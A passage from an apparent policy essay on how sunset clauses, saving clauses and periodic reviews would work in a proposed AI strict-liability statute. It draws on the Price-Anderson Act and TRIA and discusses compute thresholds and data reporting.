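The first two Price-Anderson extensions were for ten years each and the third was for 15, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) records the lapses. They did limited damage because expiry ends only the government's authority to cover new reactors. Reactors that already have cover keep it for as long as they operate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

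Expiry dates forced Congress to pay attention. Gersen quotes an aide on the House Interior Committee who said of Price-Anderson's approaching end, "So, that's our agenda and it's big." But that attention may lead to little change. In 2024, Congress renewed the law for 40 years "with the change of a single number", according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). It also made two smaller amendments. The industry had wanted a long extension. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* argued that companies would keep investing only if they were certain how the law would handle liability.

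TRIA makes the government share insurers' losses from a large terrorist attack. Congress meant it to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built the capacity to cover the risk themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) finds that terrorism insurance became widely available, but that efforts to develop a private replacement have had little success. This is only weak evidence that expiry dates stop insurers from building a market, since private reinsurers can't easily compete with government cover that has no upfront charge. Still, an insurer that must hire engineers and learn to inspect AI developers would have less reason to start if the law might expire in five years.

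The current TRIA renewal shows how early the pressure begins. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 for a seven-year extension, and in September the Senate passed its own by unanimous consent. The bills differ slightly, mainly because the House bill would raise the minimum losses for an attack to count from $5 million to $10 million. *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty* (Recamara, 2026) reported brokers' worries more than 15 months before the expiry date. By the end of September, trade groups were pressing Congress to agree on one text by year-end, according to *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end* (Recamara, 2026).

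A strict liability statute might not survive as these two laws have. Both help the industry they cover, so the industry lobbies for renewal, whereas AI developers would lobby for expiry. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, a law review article, argues that renewal depends less on the temporary law than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would replace it. If TRIA lapsed, builders and lenders might be unable to get terrorism cover, an outcome hardly anyone wants. A lapsed strict liability statute would be replaced by negligence, which many legislators already prefer.

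Congress passed the federal ban on certain assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year sunset clause, and let it lapse in 2004 after lobbying by the National Rifle Association. If a strict liability statute had a similar clause, AI developers could end it without winning a repeal vote, by stopping one chamber from holding a vote to renew it.

### A model that outlives the statute

Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027, the statute expires at the end of 2032, and the model injures someone in 2033. Whether the victim has a strict liability claim depends on whether the sunset clause excludes suits filed, injuries suffered or models released after the expiry date.

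| Model released | Injury | Suit filed | Expiry tied to suit | Expiry tied to injury | Expiry tied to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2031 | 2032 | Claim survives | Claim survives | Claim survives |
| 2027 | 2031 | 2033 | No claim | Claim survives | Claim survives |
| 2027 | 2033 | 2034 | No claim | No claim | Claim survives |
| 2033 | 2033 | 2034 | No claim | No claim | No claim |

If the 2027 model carried all of the example developer's risks from 2028 to 2037, the developer would expect to pay $270 million over those ten years under a permanent statute. A sunset clause that kept covering models released before the expiry date would leave that figure unchanged. A clause that covered only injuries before that date would cut it to $135 million. A clause that covered only suits filed before that date would cut it to $81 million if victims took two years to file, because only injuries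 from the first three years would reach court in time. These figures assume that the developer takes reasonable care and so owes nothing under negligence.

Each version needs a saving clause, which preserves certain claims after the statute ends. A federal law already preserves any liability "incurred" under a temporary federal statute, but the parties would dispute whether a developer incurs liability when it releases the model or when the model hurts someone. State laws on this vary, so a drafter shouldn't rely on them.

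If expiry depends on the suit, the clause must at least protect cases that are already in court:

> This Act applies to any action filed on or before December 31, 2032. Its expiry does not affect that action, any appeal or retrial, or the enforcement of a judgment.

This version is simple, but it would unfairly penalize victims who wait to learn how badly they are hurt, and it would override the statute's own time limit for suing.

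If expiry depends on the injury, the clause should cover illnesses that take time to appear:

> This Act continues to apply to any injury or loss that occurs on or before December 31, 2032, if the claimant sues within the time this Act allows. An illness occurs when the exposure that caused it occurs.

If expiry depends on release, the clause has to include models that never left the company, as well as later versions of old ones:

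> This Act continues to apply to harm, whenever it occurs, from any model that a covered developer began to train or released on or before December 31, 2032, and from any later version that starts from that model's weights.

Without the last phrase, a developer could make a trivial update in January 2033 and call the result a new model.

The release version is by far the best, and it works like Price-Anderson's treatment of existing reactors. A developer deciding whether to release a model in late 2032 would still face liability for everything the model did afterwards. The developer could, however, avoid the statute by waiting a few weeks, though the rules on training would cover a model already in training. The statute must also preserve whatever insurance, record-keeping and compensation arrangements those claims depend on.

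### Updating the statute without ending it

A legislature can get much of the benefit of a sunset clause by ordering a review while leaving the statute in force. In 2005, Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy to report by the end of 2021 on whether to continue or change Price-Anderson, four years before the Act was due to expire. The commission met the deadline, sending *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021) to Congress on 9 December, and recommended only modest changes. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) was dated more than a year after the deadline. An AI statute should therefore name one body to report, require automatic publication of the report and a committee hearing within, say, 90 days, and remain in force if the report is late.

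Dollar amounts don't need a review if the statute indexes them to consumer prices, as Price-Anderson does with its pooled charge. Without indexing, after ten years of 3% inflation, the ARCH Act's $1 billion property threshold would be worth about $740 million in today's money, so smaller disasters would count, and its $5 million penalty would be worth about $3.7 million. TRIA sets the total losses that insurers must bear before the government's contribution becomes permanent, and that amount now rises with their premiums rather than consumer prices. An AI statute could similarly raise required insurance as the market grew.

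A compute threshold is harder to index. A formula that raised it each year would keep the number of covered developers manageable, but a model trained with 10^26 operations won't become safer because other models are larger. Someone has to judge whether better algorithms have made smaller models dangerous, or whether better defences have made them less dangerous.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act would have required an administrator to review the thresholds for high-concern systems by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* objects that this review is one-sided, and that the administrator should also ask whether each threshold is still necessary. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews the main definitions every year and recommends changes, but the legislature has to enact them.

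The objection to letting an agency make the changes itself is that it would decide who might owe billions of dollars, which looks like a legislature's job. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justice Samuel Alito said he was willing to reconsider how much power Congress may delegate, as Adler and Walker (2020) recount. The Supreme Court has since rejected another challenge to delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), so a federal agency with clear instructions would probably be safe. Some states have stricter rules. In practice, developers would also lobby the agency every year, out of public view, and officials might favour the companies they knew best.

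A workable compromise would let the agency lower the compute threshold within a range set by the legislature, after public comment and with written reasons. Only the legislature could raise it. This one-way rule is easier to defend in a liability statute than in a permit system, because a developer that causes no harm owes no damages. That developer would still have to buy insurance, however, so the agency should be able to exempt low-risk developers from that requirement. The statute should state that each change applies only to training that begins afterwards, even though courts already refuse to assume that an agency may make retroactive rules, a principle that Gersen traces to *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988).

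### What a review would need to know

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) had been in force for more than 12 years before Congress required the Treasury to collect specific data on terrorism insurance. Until then, most of the statistics came from private surveys. An AI statute should require comparable data collection from the start, since insurers and developers will otherwise have little reason to keep the data in a usable form.

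The reviewers would need every claim and settlement, including confidential ones, with the amount and the time it took to pay. They would also need to know what insurance developers bought, at what price and with which exclusions, and which developers couldn't get any. SB 53 already requires a yearly report on critical safety incidents to the legislature and governor, as Gluck notes, but the report is anonymised. To tell whether the compute threshold was missing dangerous models, reviewers would have to see which model was involved in each incident and how much compute went into it, including for models below the threshold.

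Since catastrophes should be rare with or without the statute, the most useful evidence of its effect may be how it changed developers' behavior. The review body should be able to demand developers' internal estimates of liability, the safety measures they considered, and their reasons for adopting some and rejecting others. Developers will resist sharing this information if plaintiffs can also get it. The statute could keep the reviewers' copies confidential while leaving victims free to seek the originals from the developer through ordinary discovery.
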